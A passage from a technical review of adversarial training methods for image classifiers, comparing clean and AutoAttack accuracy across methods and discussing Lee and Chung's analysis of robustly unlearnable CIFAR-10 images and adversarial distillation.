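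Wang and colleagues built this into a method called RAAT, which uses a tenth of the normal radius for images near the boundary and adds the interpolation penalty described earlier. The two studies have the same ResNet-18 baselines. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, both in per cent and averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
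| Plain PGD | 82.92 / 46.74 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 46.32 / 17.07 |
| RPAT | 83.20 / 48.00 | 58.22 / 24.88 | 47.68 / 17.77 |
| RAAT | 83.69 / 47.94 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 46.77 / 17.88 |

The gains are small, but both methods raise clean accuracy on all three datasets, and robust accuracy falls only once, by 0.14 points. Wang and colleagues report that the weaker perturbations and the penalty each contribute. Yet Consistency-AT, an older method that penalises differences between two augmented copies of an image and doesn't weaken any perturbation, reaches 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. RAAT beats it by about a quarter of a point on each measure, which is no larger than the spread between runs.

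### What milder training gives up

Weakening every perturbation raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness, as the shorter searches in the DeepMind study did. A milder search is an improvement only if it produces a more robust model than simply changing the number of steps or the training radius would at the same clean accuracy.

A more specific objection to FAT is that, with τ = 0, it leaves images the model already misclassifies unperturbed, as MMA does. In MART's experiments, leaving such images unperturbed sharply lowered robust accuracy. A larger τ gives these images at least a few attack steps, but also makes FAT more like plain PGD.

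Weak attacks can exaggerate the benefit of softening labels, as they did for hard-example weighting. On SVHN, DPLS raised accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. The gain under A³ is still large, at nearly 7 points, but it is less than a third of the gain under PGD. The model trained with DPLS was also more than 34 points more accurate under PGD than under A³, which suggests that the softer labels made its gradients less useful to PGD.

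Liu and colleagues cite GAIRAT's failure under an adaptive attack as evidence against emphasising hard images. MMA's equally low AutoAttack accuracy weakens this argument, because MMA reduces the perturbations on hard images. Both methods use the current model to estimate how close each input is to the decision boundary, and both then train much more weakly on some inputs, so either feature could explain the low accuracy.

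Hard images can still improve robustness. Liu and colleagues started with the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added harder ones in stages. The added images kept improving robust accuracy as long as training stopped before overfitting began. Averages can also hide a drop in accuracy on particular classes. HAM, which keeps the images that these studies would soften, made its largest gains on the least robust class.

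### Images that a small network can't learn robustly

How much to soften may depend on the size of the network. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for CIFAR-10 training images that models never learn through robust training. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six training procedures with ten random seeds each, and evaluated each model at its peak robust accuracy. They call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 models got it wrong.

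| Network | Unlearnable images | Share of training set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1 |

The set shrinks by more than four fifths from the smallest network to the largest, so most of these images are hard because of the kind of model used, not because of a wrong label. Softening hard inputs in a way that suits a ResNet-18 could be too cautious for a much larger network.

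Lee and Chung explain the harm with a two-layer network. Some training images are learnable because they contain a robust feature that the network can represent, while the others contain only a robust feature that it can't. If every image is learnable, adversarial training learns the learnable feature and the robust test error approaches zero. If a small share of the images are unlearnable, the network still learns that feature, but the loss on the unlearnable images stays high, so the updates continue until the network fits random noise in at least one of them. An attacker can then exploit the network's sensitivity to that noise, and the robust test error rises to about one half or more, even on images with the learnable feature.

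In a matching CIFAR-10 experiment, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a ResNet-18's training set with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting under plain PGD training worsened as the share of unlearnable images rose.

They also studied adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities on altered images. According to the theory, a teacher that is confident about unlearnable images forces the student to memorize noise, as hard labels do, while an unsure teacher does not. They compared two teachers by the average entropy of their predictions on these images, which can range from 0 (certainty) to 2.303 (a uniform guess among ten classes). The results below are averages over five distillation methods.

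| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student, clean (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) | Fall from peak robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
| 1.882 | 85.10 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

The unsure teacher's students are nearly 10 points more robust than the confident teacher's and slightly more accurate on clean images. The two teachers differ in more than entropy, but across a wide collection of public models, teachers with higher entropy on unlearnable images also produced more robust students. Teachers that were more robust tended to produce less robust students. Early stopping would close roughly half of the gap between the two groups of students, because the confident teacher's students lose so much accuracy after their peak.

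A combined search objective can't make a network learn a feature it is unable to represent. If the search finds a more damaging point near an unlearnable image, it raises the loss that drives memorization. Lee and Chung didn't vary the search objective, but their account suggests pairing a stronger search with softer targets on these images, especially in small networks.
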